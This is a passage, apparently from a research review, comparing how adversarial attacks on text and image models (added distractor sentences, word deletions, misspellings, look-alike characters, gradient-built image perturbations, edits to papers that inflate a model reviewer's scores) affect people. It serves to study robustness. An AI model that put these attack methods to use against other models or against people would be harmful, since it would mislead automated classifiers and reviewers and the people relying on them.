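That is almost exactly people's actual score of 79.5%, so the drop can be explained without any distraction. With five versions, the same calculation gives 68.1%, below what people scored. However, some questions had fewer than five versions, and several groups tend to get the same hard question wrong, so their results weren't really independent.

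The worst-version score doesn't rule out distraction either. Readers who are right 89.2% of the time, the rate for a random version, would get two independent attempts both right 79.6% of the time. The worst-version score is consistent with both distraction and chance errors over repeated attempts, so only the random-version scores can be used to distinguish them.

In that column, people lost 3.4 points. If they answered all 1,000 sampled questions, the margin of error is about ±2.5 points, so the loss is probably real. The four main models lost about 32 points, which gives a transfer ratio of about 0.1. The ratio for all sixteen models is about 0.12. Both ratios are close to the 0.15 for one version of the added-sentence attack by Wang, Pei and colleagues.

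The added sentences might have misled more people if the workers in step 4 hadn't screened them. Those workers removed any sentence that seemed to conflict with the correct answer, and such sentences would probably have looked like rival answers to other readers too. On the other hand, part of the 3.4 points may come from the paragraph being longer and odder. Jia and Liang had no control paragraphs with a harmless extra sentence to measure that part.

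The wrong answers also suggest that the planted answer did little to mislead people. When a model went from right to wrong, it took its new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in 27.3% of such cases. A reader who picked a phrase at random from a six-sentence paragraph would choose one from the added sentence about 17% of the time, so that sentence may have attracted some readers, but most of the wrong answers people gave came from elsewhere.

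### Nonsense strings and stripped-down questions

Jia and Liang's most damaging attack adds ten words that don't form a sentence. The program starts with random common words and revises them one position at a time. At each position, it tries 20 common words and every word in the question, then keeps the one that lowers the model's expected score the most. The attack reduced the four main models' average score to 6.7.

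Jia and Liang didn't test these nonsense strings on people because, they explain, the search needs too many queries and may run a model thousands of times for a single paragraph. They could have shown people strings already built against a model, but they didn't report doing so. The strings carried over poorly even between models, which scored between 2.7 and 11.7 on strings built against them and between 25 and 61 on strings built against another model. Most readers would presumably skip ten words of gibberish at the end of a paragraph, but that is a guess.

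Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, made nonsense by deleting words and tested it on people. Their program keeps deleting the word in a question that matters least to the model's confidence, as long as the model's answer stays the same. One question was what Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on. The answer in the passage was his experiments in Colorado Springs. When the program had cut the question down to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

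Another question asks where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the program removed the word "Broncos" first. The passage names both teams' practice grounds, so nobody could then tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence barely changed. On average, the program reduced SQuAD questions to 2.27 words.

For each of three tasks, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowdworkers and the cut-down versions to another. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score fell from 80.6 with the full questions to 31.7 with the cut-down ones. On questions about pictures, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. The model's answers stayed the same because the program makes only deletions that don't change them.

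The workers' scores show that they could no longer understand the questions, not that they were misled. They had to give an answer, but no answer to "did" is correct, so even a careful reader should do badly. The fault is the model's confidence. Some model judges similarly favor answers with no content, which a later section covers.

In the third task, deleting words can change the correct answer. The reader sees a description and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. One description is of a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The program cut the second statement from "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", and the model still labelled it a contradiction. A person who sees only "dancing" would more sensibly say that it follows from the description.

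The workers' accuracy on this task depended heavily on the correct answer for the full statement. When the full statement followed from the description, cutting it down lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 27.7%, which is worse than guessing among three options. When it contradicted the description, accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 60.6%. The workers probably avoided answering "follows" when they saw a fragment, which helped them on the contradictions because "follows" was wrong there. They also had trouble telling the program's fragments from random ones. When asked whether they preferred the program's cut-down text or one with randomly deleted words, between 42% and 62% chose the program's version, depending on the task.

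### Jumbled letters slow readers down

Readers can usually work out the original words when an attack changes their spelling. Psychologists have studied this since well before anyone attacked language models, partly because of a message that spread online in the early 2000s. It cited nonexistent Cambridge research to claim that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place.

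Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences with some letters swapped. *Reading without spaces*, a later eye-movement study, gives the example "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". It reports that people read such sentences fairly fluently, but looked at words for longer and went back over them more often.

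How much swapped letters slow readers depends on where in the word the swap is. The blogger antmarakis, in *jumbled letters*, gives reading speeds of 255 words a minute for normal text, 227 for swaps in the middle of words (11% slower), 189 for swaps at the end (26% slower) and 163 for swaps at the beginning (36% slower). *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* summarizes other eye-movement research, which also found that swaps at the beginning of a word ("rpoblem") disrupt reading more than swaps in the middle ("porblem").

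Readers generally answered comprehension questions about these sentences well, so an experimenter who measured only excess error would find almost no effect, even though the swaps made reading noticeably harder. The slowdown matters in any task with a time limit, because a reader who is a third slower may not finish.

People tolerate scrambled letters less well than the online message suggested. A page from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge gives the counterexample "Arcdocnig to rrceaesh at the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint." Each word keeps its first and last letters in place, but most people struggle to read the phrase. Rayner and colleagues swapped only neighboring letters, which changes a word's appearance much less. Scrambling can also produce another real word, as when "Brain" becomes "Brian." If an attacker changed "causal" to "casual" in a medical report,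 a reader might accept the new word and misunderstand the finding.

Readers may understand a misspelled sentence without noticing the misspelling. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, people are often unaware of jumbled letters, even though their reading speed falls by 11%. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* tested comprehension and noticing misspellings separately. Participants first read sentences with swapped letters and answered questions about them while the researchers tracked their eyes. They then saw the same sentences again and circled any misspelled words they noticed.

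Something similar happens with the order of whole words. *Transposed-word effects when reading serially* (Mirault, Vandendaele and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which people judge whether a string of words is grammatical. They are slower and make more mistakes with "the white was cat big" than with "the white was cat slowly". Swapping "was" and "cat" turns the first string into a correct sentence, and readers seem to make that repair without meaning to. This habit would help an attacker hide an edit from readers, but it also gives readers the original meaning.

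### Look-alike characters and unusual typography

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could still read a text after a program replaced many of its letters with similar-looking characters. The program replaces each character with a fixed probability, such as 40% or 80%, without consulting any model. In the easiest condition, it only adds an accent or similar mark, so "c" becomes "ĉ". A harder condition allows any character that the Unicode standard describes as a form of the same letter. In the hardest condition, the program picks replacements by comparing small images of the characters, so an "h" can become a "b".

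Six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, typed out what they thought the original sentences were. Even with 80% of the characters altered, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average in every condition. With the easy replacements, they reproduced 75% of the sentences perfectly, slightly more than the 72.5% when copying clean text. The clean sentences had fewer quotation marks, which the participants often copied wrongly, so the difference probably isn't meaningful.

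A reader who gets 93% of the characters right can still misunderstand the text. If the errors fell at random, about 30% of five-letter words would contain one, although errors probably cluster in the hardest words. Most would do no harm, because anyone who sees "apout 3,000 workers" reads "about". But if one of the zeros has become an 8, the reader can't tell from the rest of the sentence. Eger and colleagues found that numbers were especially difficult to recover, and their program altered numbers only in the hardest condition. They didn't ask participants questions about the content.

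The language systems tested did much worse than people. At 40% disturbance, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on kept less than 60% of their normal score. A classifier for abusive comments held up better, losing 30% of its score only at 90% disturbance. The systems and the people did different tasks, so these figures can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio. People found accented letters much easier than the more varied replacements, while the systems did about equally badly with both.

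The systems' trouble with accented letters came mostly from how they receive text. If a program treats each character as an arbitrary symbol, "ĉ" is no closer to "c" than a Chinese character is. When Eger and colleagues converted each odd character back to the most similar ordinary one, performance on text with accented letters returned almost to normal. People do this conversion by eye, so the attack has little effect on them.

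*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* includes a larger and more recent test of how well people read disguised text. The researchers embedded short harmful phrases in ordinary text by manipulating the typography. In the first round, 120 participants compared pairs of passages and chose the one in which the phrase was easier to recognize. The researchers kept the 21 easiest of 108 typographic styles for the second round, in which 250 participants each used their phones to read 21 texts about subjects such as hotels and films. Participants said whether they could recognize harmful content fully, partly or not at all, and typed the words they had found.

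Participants reported fully recognizing the hidden phrase 83% of the time. When the researchers compared the typed words with the hidden phrases, the average fell to 80%, with individual styles ranging from 72% to 92%. Individual self-reports were less reliable than this small drop suggests. Some participants said they had recognized only part of a phrase but typed all of it. Others claimed full recognition but typed a single offensive word or copied some of the surrounding text.

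In separate surveys that contained only harmless text, people reported harmful content in about 3% of 4,940 judgments, so participants weren't simply calling everything harmful. But the 80% comes from favorable conditions, because the researchers had selected the easiest styles and told participants to look for harmful language. In the second round, they also didn't test the same phrases in ordinary print as a control. Some participants would have missed or only partly reported those too, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 20% is due to the typography.

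### Spotting edits in a scientific paper

The readers in these experiments had at most a paragraph or so to examine, but *Breaking the Reviewer* tested 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field on full scientific papers. An attacker had made small edits to some of these papers to raise the scores that a model would give. In the first part, the students saw a clean paper and an attacked one and had to say which was which, or answer that they couldn't tell. In the second, they saw only an attacked paper, were told which kind of attack it contained, and had to mark the edited paragraph.

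The published accuracy figures leave out everyone who answered that they couldn't tell. For BERT-Attack, the paper reports 50% accuracy and 72% uncertainty, which can't both be shares of the same group. All the percentages fit a group of 29 answers for each attack, so the table assumes that group size to convert them into numbers of people.

| Attack | What it changes | Picked the attacked paper | Picked the clean paper | Couldn't tell | Marked the right paragraph |
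|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | Inserts stray punctuation | 15 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| DeepWordBug | Misspells words | 8 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| TextFooler | Swaps in near-synonyms | 10 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| BERT-Attack | Swaps in words that fit the context | 4 | 4 | 21 | 2 |
| StyleAdv | Rewrites sentences in biblical style | 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Only 8 of the 29 participants picked out the misspelled paper, but 24 found the right paragraph once they knew to look for misspellings. The edits changed less than 1% of the characters in the affected sentences, and a typo or two in a long paper gives little reason for suspicion. By contrast, biblical style made a paper seem odd beside a clean one, but few participants could say which part was odd.

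Few readers noticed BERT-Attack's word swaps. Four people picked the right paper and four the wrong one, as expected from guessing, and only two found the altered paragraph. In the earlier survey of short reviews, readers who had been warned flagged most of the texts this attack had altered. A few swapped words are much harder to spot among thousands of others, especially in technical prose that readers expect to be difficult.

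*Breaking the Reviewer* describes these swaps as preserving the meaning, but its own example changes it. The original sentence says that a model can help with "implicit relation discovery", and BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit". A reviewer who read every word of the altered sentence correctly would still misunderstand the original claim. The students didn't score the papers, so the experiment can't show whether such an edit would have changed their verdicts.

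## Can image perturbations built to fool networks sway people?

Image perturbations built to fool neural networks can slightly push people's answers in the same direction as the networks' answers. The effect appeared when people saw a picture for a fraction of a second and when they had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. People who look at one perturbed picture for as long as they like mostly still see what the original showed.

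Images allow a cleaner test than swapped words do. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after small changes to its pixels, so a viewer who calls it a dog has made a mistake.

### Ten networks behind a simulated eye

An attacker needs a gradient to build a perturbation, and nobody can compute one for a human brain. Elsayed and colleagues therefore relied on transfer. Images that fool several networks tend to fool other networks too, so the team built images that fooled ten networks and showed them to people.

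In front of each network they put a filter that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does when someone looks at the center. This kept the attack from relying on fine detail that viewers couldn't see. The attack then changed the picture in small steps:

Xₙ = clip(Xₙ₋₁ − α · sign(∇ₓ J), X − ε, X + ε)

Here X is the original picture and Xₙ is the picture after n steps. J is low when the ten networks together give a high probability to the wrong label the attacker wants, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Each step moves the pixel values by α, which was 2, in the direction that lowers J. The clip function keeps every value within ε of the original. This attack takes many steps towards a chosen wrong label, unlike the panda attack, which took a single step away from the correct one.

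The limit ε was 32 on a scale of 256 levels, so people could see the changes if they looked. The researchers combined the networks by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities, which falls sharply if any network gives the target label a very low probability. For the main trials, they kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks.

The 38 participants sat in a dimly lit room and looked at a cross on a screen. A picture replaced the cross for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten masks (high-contrast random patterns) shown for 20 milliseconds each. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen, choosing between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

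The display was short so that people would make mistakes. With unlimited time, they would get nearly every clean picture right, and a weak effect wouldn't show up in their error rate.

### What the two controls rule out

Any visible noise might cause mistakes when a picture is shown for only 63 milliseconds. To check this, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version contains the same pixel changes, but they no longer line up with the cat's ears or the edge of its head.

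Flipping made the perturbation almost harmless to networks. Two networks not used in the attack classified 85–95% of the flipped pictures correctly, compared with 6–17% of the adversarial ones. People were also more accurate on the flipped pictures, though the difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). It appeared in 22 of the 35 people who did the pet task, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

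The flipped control shows that the amount of noise alone didn't cause the extra mistakes. But a perturbation that lines up with the picture could hide the features that identify a cat, while its flipped copy hides a patch of wall. People would then make more mistakes without seeing anything dog-like.

The second control addresses that possibility. In some trials, the picture showed neither of the two answer choices, and the perturbation pushed it towards one of them. The researchers accepted pictures here that fooled at least seven of the ten networks. If perturbations only hid features, people forced to choose between two wrong answers should have picked each about half the time. But all three groups picked the attacker's target more than half the time.

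The trials with no right answer show that the perturbation steered people, but those people had no chance to be correct. The comparison with flipped pictures shows that people made avoidable mistakes, but the attacker's target was the only wrong answer available, so those mistakes could have come from either steering or confusion. The spider and snake task showed the strongest steering but the weakest evidence of extra errors.

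In the trials with no right answer, the perturbations' effect on people's choices was statistically significant for quick responses but not for the slowest third. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when the perturbation had given them a clearer impression. Alternatively, the effect may have faded as people took longer to decide.

No text experiment described so far had a control as closely matched as the flipped perturbation. An equivalent test for text might compare the swaps that fooled a model on one review with equally large swaps at other places in the same review, chosen without regard to the model.

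### One experiment in two papers

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports five main experiments. The first had 38 participants, of whom 35 did the pet task, 24 the spider and snake task and 32 the vegetable task. These numbers match those from 2018, and the paper's data availability note confirms that the experiment first appeared in the earlier paper, so it can't count as a replication.

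The later paper gives a clearer estimate of the effect. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones. The analysis seems to treat the 91 combinations of person and task as separate observations, although they come from only 38 people, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

For the two networks not used in the attack, the excess error by the same comparison was about 80 points. With a human figure of 6.5 points, the transfer ratio is about 0.08, close to the 0.1 for Jia and Liang's added sentences. The match may be a coincidence, because the viewers had 63 milliseconds and the readers had no such limit.

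### What happens when people can take their time

The 2018 paper says that its perturbations generally didn't change what people saw when they had no time limit. Its evidence was informal. The researchers invited readers to look at the printed examples, and after the experiment they emailed 13 participants about a picture of a spider that hurried viewers had often taken for a snake.

They also printed an exception, a picture of a cat that looks like a dog even after long viewing. The cat's white whiskers and the original line between the top of its head and the wall are still there. But they had chosen a cat that already looked rather like a dog, and they didn't use the picture in the experiment.

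Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task online with about 50 people and no time limit. People misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, which had fooled every network in the attack, and 8.9% of the controls. Their mostly correct answers support the claim that unhurried people are generally not fooled, but the error rate was still 4.6 points higher on the adversarial pictures, a difference within the range for the brief displays.

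Inattention probably explains some of the mistakes, since 8.9% is a high error rate for telling cats from dogs without time pressure. But it doesn't easily explain the difference, because random clicking would cause as many mistakes on the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations, which were as strong as in 2018, may have covered up parts of the animals. Some pictures may instead have become genuinely ambiguous, a concern that *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raises about common attacks generally.

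Even if unhurried people had made no extra mistakes, that wouldn't prove them immune to adversarial images. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for unhurried people's resistance. Given time, the brain can send signals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones, which the ten networks couldn't do, and this may protect people against adversarial images in general. Or unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that an attack on networks of this kind wouldn't find.

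### Choosing between two versions of one picture

In their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the limit on viewing time and used much weaker perturbations, with an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same thing, so participants couldn't choose between them based on the original content.

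| | People | The two versions | Chose the version the networks favored | What else might explain the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 389 | A cat photograph made more cat-like for the networks, and the same photograph made less so | 53–55% | One version looks sharper |
| Experiment 3 | 396 | A photograph of something else pushed towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation flipped left to right | 55–57% | One version looks more distorted |
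| Experiment 4 | 389 | A photograph of something else pushed towards "cat", and the same photograph pushed towards "truck" | 55–57% | People interpret an odd question in different ways |

The percentages are 95% confidence intervals, and cats and trucks are examples of several categories. Each experiment addresses a weakness in another. In Experiment 3, the unflipped perturbation distorted the picture more noticeably, but a separate test indicated that people didn't base their choices on this.

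Experiment 4 is the most convincing. Some participants saw two versions of an omelette image and had to say which was more cat-like. In other blocks of trials, the question was about the second target instead. People's choices changed with the question, which would not have happened if they had simply preferred the sharper or more distorted version.

The researchers also found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the result, or that people responded only to conspicuous changes, such as a texture added to a clear sky. The effect grew as the perturbations became stronger.

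Networks of two quite different designs produced perturbations that swayed people. In Experiment 5, another 396 people compared versions of an image made with the two designs and judged which looked more like the target. They tended to choose the versions made with networks built on self-attention, a design that relates distant parts of an image to each other. These perturbations contained more edges, and people slightly favoured whichever version had stronger edges. This suggests that at least some perturbations that look like noise contain faint outlines people can use.

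### How large is the lean?

The paper reports these results as a "perceptual bias" of 0.03 to 0.07, meaning the distance above the 50% rate expected from random choice. A companion article, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), instead uses the term for the choice rate itself. Another result in the paper confirms that its bias figures are distances from 0.5, since it gives confidence intervals of 0.01–0.02 and 0.02–0.03 for two groups of perturbations with choice rates of 0.515 and 0.525.

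A bias of 0.06 therefore means that people chose the networks' target 56% of the time and the other version 44% of the time. One way to picture this is to suppose that the perturbation decided some choices and people guessed the rest. If it decided a share s of them:

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 0.56

This gives s = 0.12, so the perturbation would have decided about one choice in eight.

With the weakest perturbation, which changes no pixel by more than 2 levels out of 256, people in Experiment 4 chose the target 52% of the time, and a network not used in the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. By the same formula, the perturbation decided about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's, a ratio of about 0.06.

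An effect this small would not stand out in any one participant's choices. Each person made 96 choices, not counting attention checks. If these were split evenly among the four perturbation strengths, someone who chose the target 52% of the time would pick it in about 12.5 of the 24 trials at the weakest strength, compared with 12 by guessing. The effect is detectable only because nearly 400 people took part.

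People and networks also differed in which pictures swayed them most. The correlation between how strongly a picture swayed people and how strongly it swayed a network not used to create the perturbations was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. These correlations are reliably above zero but low, partly because the effect on people is so small that measurements for any single picture are noisy.

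### Why a lean is not a mistaken belief

Participants in Experiment 4 did not have to believe that the omelette was a cat. Elsayed and Mozer write that people typically felt their choices were arbitrary and still saw the original object clearly. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to identify pictures shown one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even with an ε of 16.

A perturbation can affect one task and have almost no effect on the other. As an invented example, suppose each look at a picture gives the brain a reading of how cat-like it is, these readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and a perturbation raises their average by 0.2.

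- When people compare two versions of a vase, the perturbed one gives the higher reading 56% of the time.
- When people say what a single picture shows, they call the vase a cat only if the reading passes a threshold. If the average reading for a vase is 4 units below it, the perturbation raises the error rate from about 3 in 100,000 to about 7 in 100,000.
- If a very brief glimpse leaves the average only 1 unit below the threshold, the same perturbation raises the error rate from 16% to 21%.

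The perturbation does the same thing in all three cases, but whether it changes a viewer's answer depends on how close they already were to changing it. Brief displays and side-by-side comparisons bring people close to changing their answers, so these methods are good for detecting weak influences but poor for estimating how often people would be wrong in ordinary life.

The question in Experiment 4 also has no correct answer. Neither version of the omelette picture shows a cat, so someone swayed into picking the left one hasn't been misled into an error.

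The experimenters told participants to use their own perceptual judgment, but also that their answers would be compared with a machine's. Some participants may have tried to guess the machine's answer. That seems more plausible for the stronger perturbations, where people could see a difference to reason about, than for changes of 2 levels.

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even a weak influence could matter if it reached a very large number of people. They give the example of making a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, and say it is still unknown whether an attack could do this. The experiments tested people who had almost nothing else to base a choice on. Voters usually have other information about a candidate, so the bias people showed when choosing between two pictures of the same omelette is little help in predicting how many votes such a photograph would change.

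### Can people guess the machine's answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people adversarial images and asked them to work out which label a network had given each one. They described the network to participants as a machine that identifies pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers.

Many of the pictures were "fooling images" rather than altered photographs. A program had evolved these abstract patterns until a network called AlexNet confidently labelled them as familiar objects. For example, AlexNet labelled a round golden blob a bagel. When people had to choose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

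The researchers ran eight experiments with five sets of images, including handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with misleading textures. For most of the experiments, they reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, and this share was always above 80%. They concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to a machine's mistakes.

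In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this share is a poor measure of how much people agreed. In the experiments with 48 possible labels, someone who agreed with AlexNet on just 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing above chance, as did half of the people who agreed on exactly one image. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing above chance by this method.

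They went back to the original data and worked out the average agreement instead.

| What people did | Share of people above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between the machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Chose between the machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guessed the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
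| Labelled the image themselves from 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Matched a label to one of eight images of colored static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guessed how the machine misread a digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Guessed the label of a photograph with noise in a corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Guessed the label of a textured object | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, so Zhou and Firestone were right that people can infer something about the machine's answer from the images. But with 48 labels, people disagreed with the machine about 90% of the time. None of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with it on at least half of the images.

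A few images contributed much of the agreement. One image that AlexNet labelled a chain-link fence looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

### Agreement under tighter controls

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by color or shape. A golden blob is more likely to be a bagel than a pinwheel, even if it doesn't look like a bagel. To test this, they showed people ten of the images, each with four labels that all shared some visible feature with the picture. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other labels were lighter, missile and table lamp.

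Agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A second group saw the same images with randomly chosen alternatives and agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The network chose its label from 1,000 categories, including the competing ones, with more than 99% confidence.

This test is strict, perhaps too strict. The researchers picked alternatives they thought fit the image, which almost guarantees that people will find the choice hard. In a later experiment, they based the alternatives on labels other people had suggested for the same images. Agreement fell below chance, which is unsurprising when the wrong answers are close to what people say spontaneously. Alternatives chosen this way probably understate how similar people are to networks, while random ones overstate it.

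Another experiment avoids the problem. The researchers generated their own images of colored static, each of which a network put in a category with more than 99% confidence. They showed 200 people three of these images at a time, alongside five photographs of the category, and asked which of the three contained such an object. People agreed with the network no more often than chance, and they didn't reliably pick out any of the images. Zhou and Firestone had found some agreement on static, so the result depends on how a program makes the images as well as how experimenters ask about them.

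The two teams also disagree about why people fail to see the machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture, even if forced to choose, but they blamed the limits of human eyesight more than any difference between how people and machines recognize objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that many attacks use changes that people can easily see but ignore, such as a new color or an unusual pose.

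Veerabadran and colleagues later found that people lean towards the target at an ε of 2. Those changes are also very hard to see, so the finding somewhat weakens Zhou and Firestone's doubt. It doesn't settle the panda case, because Veerabadran's team built their perturbations against six networks together and made them withstand rotation and resizing, whereas the panda attack did neither.

People agree with one another much more than they agree with networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found that this is also true of robustified models, which developers train on adversarial examples so that small perturbations change their output less. They used images built to make such models disagree with one another.

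### Why guessing the answer is not being fooled

A person can guess that a machine labeled an image "bagel" without believing that it shows a bagel. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that participants had truly recognized most of the images. They distinguish looking like a thing from looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one.

Zhou and Firestone's experiment with digits shows most clearly the difference between guessing a network's mistake and being fooled by the image. An attack had altered each digit so that a network misread it, for example taking a 4 for a 7. Earlier research had found that people still read the original digit, so Zhou and Firestone removed that digit from the possible answers and asked people to choose the next best one. Those who picked the machine's answer had correctly guessed what a 4 might be mistaken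 for, probably while still seeing a 4.

One of their experiments did ask people directly, "What is this?" But participants had to choose from 48 object names, with no option for an abstract pattern, so someone who saw only orange and yellow shapes still had to name an object. The pattern had also never been a picture of anything, so there was no correct answer for the perturbation to lead them away from.

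The distinction also applies to text. A reader who is told that a program altered a film review to fool a classifier might well guess that the classifier called it positive, while still correctly reading the review as a complaint.

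## What decides whether an attack on a model also works on a person?

For images, whether an attack also works on a person depends heavily on which model the attacker used. Perturbations built against ordinary networks barely affect what people report seeing, but perturbations of the same size built against networks made robust to such attacks can change most of their answers. For text, researchers have tested few of the likely factors on human readers.

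### The same perturbation size with different guide models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, built perturbations against four versions of ResNet50, an artificial neural network (ANN). Each version served as a guide model, which is the model a program uses to optimise a perturbation before people see it. One version was an ordinary network, and the other three were robustified by training each on perturbations of a different size (1, 3 or 10).

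Size here means the overall length of the perturbation:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Each δ is the change to one color value on a scale from 0 to 1, and each picture has 150,528 of these values. The main results use perturbations up to size 30. A perturbation of size 30 spread evenly over the picture changes every value by about 20 levels out of 256. One confined to a tenth of the picture can change the values there by about 62 levels. Two photographs from the dataset are typically about 130 apart, and people still recognize a photograph after random noise of size 30 is added.

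The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and people then had unlimited time to choose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. When size-30 perturbations came from the guide model trained at size 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the program targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, at the same size, had no such effect.

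Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, whereas Elsayed and colleagues, who attacked ordinary networks, had relied on very brief displays to get a clear effect. But 800 milliseconds is too short to study a picture, so the experiment can't show what people would report if they had longer.

Training at size 3 made the perturbations more effective on people than training at size 1 or size 10, so more robust training didn't always help. The perturbations also had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as they disrupted those of a second network with the same design and training.

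### Did the pictures still show the original animal?

Gaziv and colleagues scored every answer against the category of the original photograph, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of answers were mistakes. If the perturbation in effect draws a bird over a dog, someone who answers "bird" may be describing the picture correctly.

The attack can create recognizable animal pictures from scratch. When the researchers started from pure noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time, although the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found something similar with models that predict brain responses. Perturbations from the robustified versions changed pictures in recognizable ways, while those from standard versions looked like noise.

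For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a highly robust network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as horse, truck and ship. Under a standard set of attacks, the network still misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those attacked pictures. The paper reports that the three people were right about 64% of the time on average, well below their accuracy on the clean versions.

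The researchers classed 727 of the pictures (28%) as "invalid", meaning they no longer fitted their original label. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. Of the invalid pictures, 39% were "deceptive", meaning the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

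About 280 of the pictures that fooled the network (11%) also led most of the human participants to the same wrong answer. Only three people took part, all from the research team, so the share could be quite different in a larger group.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark, much as text-attack researchers discard texts that change readers' labels. They treat a changed human answer as a sign that the picture has changed, while Gaziv's team treats it as a disruption of human perception. Neither study asked people to compare the perturbed picture with the original and say whether the original animal was still visible, so neither can distinguish misled viewers from viewers who correctly saw something new. Both studies show that perturbations built against robust networks often change what people see.

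### The shared-cue hypothesis

These results suggest the hypothesis that an attack transfers to people to the extent that the model relies on the same cues they do. An ordinary network may recognize a dog partly from faint pixel patterns that people ignore. If changing those patterns is the easiest way to change the network's answer, the attack will not alter the dog's ears and muzzle. Training for robustness makes the network less sensitive to such patterns, so the attack may have to alter the ears and muzzle, which people also use.

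The way perturbations transfer between networks fits this account. Gaziv's team tested each guide model's perturbations on a second network of the same kind whose training started from different random settings. The perturbations transferred better between robustified networks than between ordinary ones. An ordinary network apparently has quirks that another network of the same kind doesn't fully share.

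But the hypothesis is circular if the only evidence that a network shares people's cues is that its perturbations work on people. Testing it requires a separate measure of how similar the network's cues are to people's. Four versions of one network are also too few to show that transfer rises with similarity.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, came closer to a direct test by making networks more like particular people. They first generated about 20,000 images of handwritten digits that were ambiguous to networks or that different networks classified differently, for example as a 3 or a 7. They had answers from 246 people after excluding inattentive participants.

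The networks were poor at predicting which images would divide people. For one network, VGG, the correlation between its uncertainty and the spread of people's answers was 0.08. Training VGG on people's answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

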